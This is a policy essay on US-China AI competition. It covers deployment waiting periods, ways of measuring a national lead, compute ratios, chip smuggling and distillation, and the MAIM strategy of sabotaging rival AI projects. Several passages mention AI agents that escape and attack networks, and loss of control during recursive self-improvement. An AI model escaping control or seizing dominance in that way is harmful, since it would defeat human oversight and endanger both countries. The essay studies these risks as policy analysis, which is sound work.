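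Amodei's draft rules apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which weakens the objection about open-weight models. On superintelligence, he proposes slowing China by other means, especially tighter controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and the research group Forethought also argues that the United States has room to slow down.

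Whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead depends on the length of the delay. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If every American company copied Anthropic's six-week postponement and China did not, the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. A delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds. The objection that China would catch up therefore has little force against a 14-day wait, but it is serious against any American slowdown long enough to make a large difference to safety.

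### What arms control would require

Pacing has a diplomatic advantage over a limit designed only to stop a rival, because either government may want time for safety work even if the ranking stays the same. AI agents that escape and attack computer networks can harm both countries. China, as the country behind, might still ask for something in return. The terms could let it catch up to an agreed level before the common limit applied, or set a ceiling that both countries would eventually reach.

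The rules would also have to cover governments. Amodei's proposals are for companies, and if a treaty slowed only companies, each side would suspect the other of continuing at full speed in military laboratories.

A direct limit on speed would be very hard to enforce with present methods. If a treaty allowed twice the historical rate, METR's interval for Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8 times that rate, would include both a company well within the limit and one far over it. In a year at 2.8 times the historical rate, a cheat would gain almost five months of progress at the permitted speed, which is most of a six-month lead. Inspectors would also need months of scores to estimate a company's speed, so their warning would come late. The same delay would make a sudden doubling of a rival's speed a poor threshold for intervention, even though it might alarm a government more than any other change.

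A waiting period is easier to check because it concerns dates and particular models. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a short digital fingerprint of each new model's parameters with an auditor, then wait a set number of days before using the model internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The rule would compare each model with the last one to complete its wait, so a developer could not avoid it by making many small improvements. In an emergency, the auditor could release one model early for a specific task.

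The fingerprint identifies the model the developer filed, but it can't be used to find one the developer kept secret. Inspectors would have to trace the computing power used for training and then confirm that nobody was using the waiting model for research. Embedded evaluators with access to the company's computing logs could do some of this.

If rival states inspected each other, however, the evaluators could not all come from an organisation that the inspected side trusted, and the inspected side could not have Anthropic's right to redact. Chinese inspectors would need to see the kind of evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public because it could speed up other developers, and American inspectors in China would need the same access. IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and using the official dialogue between the United States and China to prepare ways of checking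 compliance. Until such methods can confirm a country's pace without revealing how it achieved it, each government would have to share information that would help its rival in order to prove that its own progress was slow.

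## A lead over the rival as the measure

The argument over slowing AI down depends largely on how far the United States is ahead of China and how much of that lead it could safely give up. Some Americans treat the lead itself as the goal, so having enough AI would mean staying a certain distance ahead. Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that a claim to lead in AI means little until someone specifies in which capabilities, by how much and for how long.

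A *lead* usually means one of three things: how many months a rival's best model is behind the best in the world, the ratio of the two countries' computing power, or how widely each country's economy and armed forces use AI. In 2026 these measures gave very different results for the same two countries.

### Months behind the best model

Researchers measure a lead in months by scoring a Chinese model and looking up when American models first reached the same score. Epoch AI found, using its capabilities index, that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind (CAISI 2026).

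Three months later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* put the new gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated estimate of six to nine.

British and American government testers found K3 much weaker at hacking than the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while those models reached step 28.5. K3 did not run code of its own choosing on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

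The table adds two Epoch AI estimates for open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. The more recent estimate comes from *Leading AI companies*.

| Source | Period | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, general ability | About 8 months |
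| Epoch AI | Early 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Interconnects | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the best American models, general ability | 3 to 5 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

Timing explains part of the disagreement. A follower's lag grows while its developers work on the next model and drops when they release it. CAISI measured the lag before Kimi K3 came out, and Interconnects estimated it just afterwards.

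The measured lead also depends on the method of comparison, because scores rarely match exactly. Suppose that American models scored 140 in January and 150 in July, and that a Chinese model scores 146 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind if researchers compare it with the January model and three months behind if they use the July one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to the scores. In this example, a straight line between the two American scores would put the Chinese model about five and a half months behind.

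Some widely quoted figures for the gap between American and Chinese AI are percentages. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent in October.

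A small gap in test scores can correspond to a long lag in time. If American models took a year to raise their score on a nearly saturated test from 94 to 97, a Chinese model that scored 94 at the end of that year would be about 3 percent behind in score but a year behind in time.

### Computing power

The American lead in compute is much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, or roughly 7 to 1. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for Forethought, uses a ratio of about 9 to 1. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) classifies chips by owner instead of location. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, or about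 14 to 1.

Some of the difference comes from smuggled chips, which the ownership figures leave out. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, but the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The unit also matters, because China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models, according to a Yam News report on Epoch AI's data.

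Epoch AI's ownership figures also leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and nobody knows how many there are. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of 9 million, out of about 20 million sold worldwide since 2022. If China has a tenth of that total at home, the rented chips would raise the compute available to its companies by a third at the lower bound and multiply it by more than five at the upper bound.

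A ratio of compute can be converted into months of growth. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, the ninefold American lead in compute equals about 22 months of growth, several times longer than the American lead in models.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that a country with far fewer chips can still train a few good models, because even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their leading ones. The chip shortage instead results in fewer experiments, fewer strong AI companies and less capacity to serve users.

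### Economic and military use

Measures of economic use give conflicting results. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Yet on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models' share rose from about 20 percent to 48 percent in the year to June 2026, according to Bloomberg figures in Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic* (2026). Both can be true because Chinese models are much cheaper, and users of the open-weight ones don't have to pay the companies that made them.

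Evidence on military use is thinner. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged that Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. According to a summary on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网), which published a translation, energy use and slow responses had so far prevented wide deployment. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says China's military is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles.

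A lead in AI cannot be reduced to a single ratio. Bauschard imagines an American model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while Chinese systems run in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. In that case, which country is ahead depends on what each government wants to do.

### Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic wanted the United States to secure an AI lead of 12 to 24 months over China, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic's paper, published in May 2026, argues that "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" if Washington acts against chip smuggling, offshore computing and the copying of American models. According to the paper, the lead at the time was "at least several months".

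The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed these loopholes and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China can't match a major American advance of that year until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects that lead to deter aggression, give Washington leverage in negotiations, and give democracies time to set rules for AI. In the other, American policymakers have not acted and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains the advantage by deploying its slightly weaker models faster across its economy and armed forces.

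The 12-to-24-month range is a target, not a sufficiency metric. In the favourable scenario the lead is still growing, and Anthropic describes the competition as having no finish line. The paper does not explain why setting the rules should take 12 months instead of six. The unfavourable scenario also counts against measuring a lead in months, since the country with the better models still loses ground.

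ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of asserting such beliefs with unfounded confidence and ignoring contrary evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because they would hold back its Chinese competitors. That is a reason to want a better argument for the number, though it doesn't make Anthropic's paper wrong.

### What more compute buys

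Parrack argues that the United States should rely on its advantage in chips more than on its few months' lead in research. One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. That lets it run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but research does not speed up in proportion, because some steps have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that the American laboratory would work about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. These two figures imply:

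research speed ratio = (compute ratio)^0.51

The exponent is ln 1.9 / ln 3.5, or about 0.51, so speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. An American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with 29 percent of its own compute. With 57 percent, it would be using twice the Chinese laboratory's compute and would work about 1.4 times as fast. Parrack would use the rest for safety and security. The result is sensitive to the exponent, for which there is little direct evidence. With all its compute, the American laboratory would work about 1.5 times as fast as the Chinese one if the exponent were 0.3, and 2.4 times as fast if it were 0.7.

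More compute also lets a country run more copies of its models. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, Parrack expects the United States to be able to deploy about nine times as many AI workers as China, and to field several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left over as China, because (9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 17. If three American companies each matched it separately, the ratio would be 15.

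Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail, one of which is that China might pool its compute in a national project while American companies stay divided. Parrack replies that even if China put half its compute into research, each leading American laboratory could match it with a small fraction of its own. Epoch AI's data offer some support for this. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than twice what is in China, although it rents out some of it and needs much of the rest for its own products.

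The United States might also slow down and then have its export controls fail. This would weaken the argument considerably, because the advantage in chips is supposed to make slowing down safe. If the ratio between the two laboratories fell from 3.5 to 1.5, the American advantage in speed would fall from 1.9-fold to about 1.2-fold. Washington can also loosen the controls itself, and in April Nvidia was preparing to export its H200 chip to China.

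The United States might also lose its lead by accident, because estimates of the lead range from three to eight months. A government that planned to give up four months of an eight-month lead would fall behind if the true figure was three. By Parrack's numbers it could recover quickly, since a laboratory three months behind but working 1.9 times as fast would catch up in a little over three months. But the 1.9 figure is for equally capable AI, and a rival that had pulled ahead would have better AI to help with its research. Parrack falls back on the argument that the United States could still deploy far more AI than China if the two were level.

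### What a month is worth

A lead of a fixed number of months grows in importance as progress speeds up. If capability doubles every T months, a lead of L months gives the leader this advantage:

capability ratio = 2^(L/T)

If capability doubles every six months, a six-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as its rival. If the doubling time falls to three months, the same lead makes it four times as capable.

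| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2× | 1.4× | 2× |
| 6 months | 1.4× | 2× | 4× |
| 12 months | 2× | 4× | 16× |
| 24 months | 4× | 16× | 256× |

Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months could therefore mean an advantage of anywhere from 2-fold to 256-fold, depending on the doubling time. If a follower's lag shrank from six months to four while the doubling time fell from six months to three, the leader's advantage would still grow from 2-fold to 2.5-fold.

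Epoch AI's index shows the same effect in real data. In early 2026, open-weight models were eight points behind, a lag of four months. The best models had gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace eight points would have equaled seven months. At six points a year, the pace of models that do not reason before answering, the lag would have been 16 months. A treaty or strategy that specified a lead in months would have to be revised whenever the pace of progress changed.

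### How a lead shrinks

A follower can shorten its lag by copying. In *distillation*, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which saves much of the work of creating training data. Developers often distill their own models, but American companies forbid competitors to distill theirs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

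Distillation may copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 did so much worse on cyber tests than on other tests. One plausible reason is that American companies' safeguards block many requests for help with hacking, leaving fewer good answers to copy.

Theft could erase an eight-month lead overnight. Parrack warns that the United States can't rely on its lead while another state could steal a model's weights (its trained parameters) or the methods behind it. Without help, the leading laboratories are not on course to stop a state from doing so. But the thief would gain no chips, so a country with a ninth of its rival's compute could still run only about a ninth as many copies of the model.

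Chinese companies have also used restricted chips without importing them. Anthropic's paper cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models in South-East Asian data centres. They could do this because American export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Washington can now refuse chips to a foreign data centre because of its customers. But officials can enforce the rule only if they know who those customers are, and the essay on rented compute suggests that cloud companies have not been sharing that information with the government. The rule also does not cover distillation or chips that smugglers have already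 delivered.

The effect on China's lag could still be large. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. An extra six months between releases would add about six months to the company's lag just before each new model. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave China up to nine months behind. Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to make up the shortage soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

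### Whether a lead can be enough

A lead can be enough for a limited task. With early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If defenders need four months to repair the flaws that a new model can exploit, a four-month lead over attackers is enough, and a 12-month lead adds little. All of Bauschard's questions can be answered in this example: the lead is in finding software flaws, it is four months long, and it has to last until the repairs are finished. A rival can also benefit, because Chinese users of Firefox receive the same repairs.

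When governments want a lead for general security, their requirements can conflict. If the United States and China each need to be 12 months ahead of the other to feel safe, no outcome can satisfy both. Requiring a lead means demanding superiority, which the Soviet government refused to accept as a basis for arms talks in 1969. It also sets no level at which either country can stop, because only relative strength counts.

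A larger lead may not make the leader safer. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI projects before an American advantage became permanent. The danger would be greatest if they feared that the lead could eventually allow the United States to defeat nuclear retaliation.

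### The naval ratio of 1922

An agreed ratio might avoid some of these problems, because the weaker country would know its position would not get worse. The best-known precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan accepted a permanent third place, and the treaty ended an expensive race to build battleships.

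Unequal fleets could both be enough because fleets are weaker far from home. Suppose that an attacking force keeps only a fraction d of its strength by the time it reaches the enemy. Both countries can then match an attack as long as:

larger force / smaller force ≤ 1/d

At 5 to 3, d can be no more than 0.6, so an American fleet would have to lose at least 40 percent of its strength on the way to Japan. That was plausible for ships thousands of miles from their repair yards, and the treaty made it more plausible by banning new fortifications on many Pacific islands. Even so, many Japanese naval officers believed they needed 70 percent of American tonnage.

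If the United States had nine times as much compute as China, an American attack would have to lose eight-ninths of its strength for China to be equally secure. Distance would not cause that loss, because AI agents are not weakened by crossing an ocean. Defenders may have other advantages, such as knowing their own networks, but nobody has shown that these are large enough to offset a ninefold gap in compute.

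One advantage of a compute ratio over the fixed cap on training is that the ratio would not change if both countries adopted the same better algorithms, because the effective compute of each would rise by the same factor. It would shift only if one country kept its best methods to itself. But inspectors would have to count smuggled and rented chips as well as declared ones, and the current uncertainty about rented chips alone is larger than China's entire domestic stock.

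The naval powers had an easier task because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. They still moved part of their competition into cruisers, since the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number. Japan, which had found 60 percent of the American tonnage too little, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. A ratio that froze computing power at 9 to 1 would give China 11 percent of the American total.

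## The ability to disable a rival's AI project as the measure

A country with a ninth of its rival's computing power cannot expect to match the rival's AI, but it might be safe in second or even third place if it can stop the rival from turning a lead into dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a deterrence strategy on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

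Under a strategy called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage any rival project that looked like a bid for AI dominance. Each government would hold back because it expected the others to carry out the threat.

### Why a state would sabotage a rival

If a rival built superintelligence and kept control of it, the rival might be able to overpower other countries, and if it lost control, the system itself might threaten them. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a government that understood this would try to disable the project before it succeeded.

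In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the speed at which the leader could develop new weapons is a greater danger than any single weapon. They doubt that promises would help. An American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, for example, would do little to reassure Russia.

The activity they most want to deter is an *intelligence recursion*, a form of recursive self-improvement in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. It would let the leader extend its lead, and it is also a likely point for a developer to lose control, since humans would be supervising very little of the work.

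MAIM's responses form an *escalation ladder* that starts with covert interference and rises through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities to wider hostilities. Each step gives the target a chance to stop. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the attacker cannot know in advance whether the milder measures will be enough, which is a practical reason to try them first.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states already have the motive and the means for sabotage. They propose several measures to make it less likely to cause a war:

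- Governments explain in advance which projects would provoke a response and how the response would escalate.
- Companies build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- Inspections and other forms of transparency help governments to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers.
- Governments avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals take it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

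### How reliable the threat must be

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) implies that a state has enough when it can reliably stop a rival's bid for dominance, whatever its own rank in AI. Russia could meet this standard with a weak AI industry, while the country with the best models might fail it. Two rivals can also meet it at the same time, which they could not do if the standard were being ahead. The ability to sabotage a rival's project is a deterrence floor, the minimum a state needs to deter its rivals. The intervention threshold is the point at which a state would use that ability, which in MAIM is a rival's pursuit of recursive self-improvement.

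To turn this into a sufficiency metric, someone would have to specify how reliable the sabotage must be. Suppose that a state gains G if its bid for dominance succeeds and loses L if sabotage stops it. The bid is not worth making if the chance that sabotage works is greater than:

G / (G + L)

Sabotage must work at least 90 percent of the time if the gain is nine times the loss, and at least 99 percent of the time if the gain is 99 times the loss. When the loss is ten times the gain, as it might be with nuclear retaliation, a 9 percent chance is enough.

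MAIM may be at the demanding end of this range. In a RAND commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object that a state loses about as much by halting its AI project as by having a rival disable it. A state that expects to lose the project either way might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that continues. Such a state would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose less alarming research methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would also learn more about its intentions. These are real benefits, but they amount to slowing and influencing the project, not stopping it.

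MIRI describes the choice using two kinds of deterrence. *Deterrence by denial* makes an attempt likely to fail, while *deterrence by punishment* threatens the rival with harm even if the attempt succeeds. If sabotage cannot guarantee failure, the deterring state has to add the threat of punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. This threat raises L, so deterrence can work with less reliable sabotage, but it also makes war more likely.

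### Compared with assured destruction

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two work very differently.

| | Assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| When a state acts | After a nuclear attack | Before a rival completes its project |
| Effect on the target | Permanent ruin | A setback from which the project may recover |
| Trigger | A nuclear attack, which is unmistakable | A disputed judgement about a rival's research |
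| Identifying the attacker | Usually easy | May be difficult |
| What the state must preserve | Forces that can retaliate | A way of disabling the rival's project |

The most important difference from nuclear deterrence is when a government has to act. A government with a secure second strike can wait until it is sure that an attack has happened. Under MAIM, a government has to act on a forecast, because if it waits for proof, it may be too late to stop the rival.

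Mazarr concludes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could launch a successful first strike on the other's nuclear forces, whereas MAIM requires both sides to remain able to launch one on the other's AI projects.

A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why a second strike is so valuable. In a nuclear standoff, the prize must be worth at least this much before a first strike pays:

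(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the other side's ability to retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is a fixed cost. With D = 100 and I = 1, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile if the prize is worth at least about 12. At a 10 percent chance, the prize must be worth at least 910. In the model's AI race, the winner completely dominates the loser, who can't punish it afterwards. A government that believed this would have a strong motive to act early.

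Hendrycks and Khoja consider many of these comparisons irrelevant. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and never meant it to work by retaliation. They think the risk of sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody could prove who was responsible. They also expect less of MAIM than the world has expected of nuclear deterrence, since MAIM would only have to hold for some years while states developed ways to verify an agreement.

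The Iranian comparison supports the idea that states will attack a technology before it becomes a weapon. It is weaker evidence that they would attack a nuclear power's technology, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### The time left to act

Sabotage can work only if it comes early enough:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time left before the project becomes decisive

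Suppose a rival's project will become decisive in eight months. If a government needs three months to detect it, one to decide what to do, and one to act, it finishes with three months to spare. If the time left halves to four months, the same government is a month too late. It could still succeed by cutting detection to less than two months. But if the time halves again to two months, even instant detection would not help, because deciding and acting take up all of it.

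The time left could easily halve, because the remaining work takes half as long when AI doubles the speed of research. METR estimated that AI had roughly doubled the speed of research at Anthropic by October 2026. Governments will not necessarily make decisions any faster.

Analysts disagree widely about how long a recursion would last. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, which they consider plenty of time to respond. MIRI takes seriously the possibility that a recursion would be too fast for a rival to identify and stop. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a fast takeoff within minutes, hours or days. MAIM could be practical at the slow end of this range, but no government could carry out a gradual escalation in a few days.

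The time left can shrink even if both countries obey an agreement to stop. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development by two countries, one of them six months behind the other. Their models do not improve during the pause, but their computing power continues to double every six months. If the country behind secretly resumed development, it would therefore catch up sooner the later it started:

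| Start of the secret programme | Time to reach the leader's frozen level |
|---|---|
| Beginning of the pause | 12 months |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months |

A leader that needed ten months to detect and respond to a breach would be safe at the beginning but too slow a year later. In Gan's model, the leader responds by restarting its own programme, but a leader that used sabotage instead would also have to act before a deadline.

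Gan also finds that stopping a breach takes much more monitoring than deterring one. In the example, the country that is behind gains enough from the agreement that a 32 percent chance of detection in time would deter it, if it is rational, from cheating at the start. If it cheated anyway, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring.

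The required monitoring increases as the deadline shortens, until it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. In Gan's main example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules it out from the start. Gan chose the payoffs to illustrate the mechanism, so these figures are not forecasts.

They also depend on what "decisive" means. In Gan's scenario, a country that breaks out at the start of a planned 36-month pause overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader still reaches the highest level of capability first after the pause ends. The breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because the country can use it before its rival catches up.

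### Seeing a rival's progress

Detection time may be the hardest of these quantities to control. Arnold, a political scientist, thinks MAIM relies too heavily on observing chips, computing power and data centres, since better methods can matter just as much. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials and many AI developers, partly because the company had achieved so much by improving its methods.

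Arnold adds that several companies are working on advanced AI at many sites, which gives intelligence agencies more to watch. Spying brings a further difficulty because information about a rival's progress may also help the spy's own country catch up.

Arnold thinks that China has had an easier task than the United States, since security at American laboratories is weak, while Chinese companies work closely with a state that has few limits on counterintelligence. But China might misjudge what it sees. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney writes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that the current type of model will lead to superintelligence.

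Observers might miss a real bid for dominance, or they might take chips stockpiled for a national cloud service as evidence of one. False alarms could be common even if intelligence were fairly good. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is making a bid in a given year, and that analysts raise the alarm in 90 percent of real cases and 10 percent of harmless ones. Out of every 1,000 such years, analysts would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

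Arnold fears that this uncertainty could reinforce itself. If each government suspects that the other is about to attack its AI project, each has a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but argue that it would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence. Intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects whether or not their governments adopt MAIM. In their view, MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections, because a country that lets others see what it is doing is less likely to be attacked by mistake.

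MIRI finds this circular because a government must be able to see a dangerous project before it can make a believable threat against it, but the threat is supposed to persuade the rival to let the government look. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with espionage and become more dependable as states add inspections. This is possible, but the most dangerous period might come before the inspections do.

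### Deciding when a rival has gone too far

Even with better observation, a government would still have to decide what to look for. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no equivalent of a nuclear launch. A country could approach superintelligence through many small steps, none of which seemed serious enough to justify an attack. Strategists call this *salami slicing*.

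Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a fleet of AI systems designing the next generation by themselves would be a clear enough reason to act. The difficulty is that AI could do nearly all of the research while humans still did a little. Suppose that the AI's part takes almost no time, so that only the human part slows the project down:

maximum speed-up = 1 / human share of the work

If humans still did 5 percent of the original work, research could run up to 20 times as fast, and if they did 1 percent, up to 100 times as fast. A laboratory could therefore gain most of the speed its rivals feared without crossing a red line drawn at full autonomy.

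MIRI adds that capabilities tend to improve together, so a company that trains a model to be better at general programming is also likely to make it better at AI research, whether or not it intends to. If a government drew the line at the ability to automate research, it might have to treat almost every new leading model as a possible breach.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Courts also apply words like "reasonable" without defining them exactly. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some terms, such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), are too vague.

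Delaney supports them with the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody knows exactly what a pilot would have to do for NATO to shoot the aircraft down, but Russia is probably more cautious than it would be if NATO never responded.

These examples show that vague threats can deter, but they concern events such as a power cut or an aircraft crossing a border. A government knows when one of these has happened, even if it hasn't decided how to respond. But the two governments might disagree about whether a recursion had begun.

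Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state could use early, limited escalation to warn a rival that it had gone too far. This is in tension with their argument that sabotage does not have to be traceable, because escalation works as a warning only if the target knows who is behind it and why. A company that suffers an unexplained failure may blame its own engineers, and even if it suspects sabotage, it may not know which government objected or to what.

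MIRI would move the red line to an earlier and more visible stage, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. This would leave more time to respond and reduce disputes about what had happened. But it would mean stopping advanced AI well before anyone knew a particular system was dangerous, and giving up some of its benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that better transparency could support earlier red lines, though they would prefer states to continue safer development.

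### Delay and dispersal

Even if a government detects the project in time and correctly judges it dangerous, the sabotage may not last. MIRI notes that developers closely track a model's performance during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild data centres or move its work elsewhere.

MIRI also cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges but probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. These exercises are few, and their results depend partly on the organisers' assumptions.

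Repeated sabotage can limit how fast a rival's AI project advances. Suppose an attacker can strike every six months and each strike destroys four months of progress. The project gains two months of progress in every six, so it runs at a third of its normal speed. If the developer learns to limit the loss to one month, the project runs at five-sixths of its normal speed. To stop the project, each strike would have to destroy six months of progress.

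Dispersal makes complete success harder. Suppose that a project has ten independent sites, any one of which could finish the work, and that an attacker has a 90 percent chance of disabling each. The chance of disabling all ten is:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

A method that usually works against one site would therefore fail about two times in three against the whole project. To have a 90 percent chance of disabling all ten sites, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99 percent at each.

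Nuclear planners could more easily tolerate some failed strikes. If they launched ten warheads, each with a 90 percent chance of reaching its target, they could expect nine to get through, and the threat of that damage might well be enough to deter. Under MAIM, a rival's AI project could still succeed if a single site survived.

But the result depends on how many sites the project needs. If it needs at least three, the attacker only has to disable eight of the ten, and has about a 93 percent chance of doing so. The sites might also share a weakness that could let one successful attack disable them all.

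Hendrycks and Khoja therefore emphasise that AI development is still concentrated. The leading projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres that are too large and produce too much heat to hide easily underground. The supply of advanced chips also depends on a few vulnerable companies. Dispersing and protecting this infrastructure would take years and leave less money for research.

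There is a good case that sabotage could seriously delay a rival's AI project today. The case for using the ability to sabotage as a lasting standard is weaker, because more efficient training would let developers do the same work with fewer chips at smaller sites. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run that needed ten sites would need only one after a little over two years.

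### Whether sabotage would start a war

A state that can carry out sabotage may still not dare to. Mazarr, restating the commentary he wrote with Rehman and Mueller, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The three also doubt that intelligence would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. They foresee a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each government searching for signs that the other is about to succeed.

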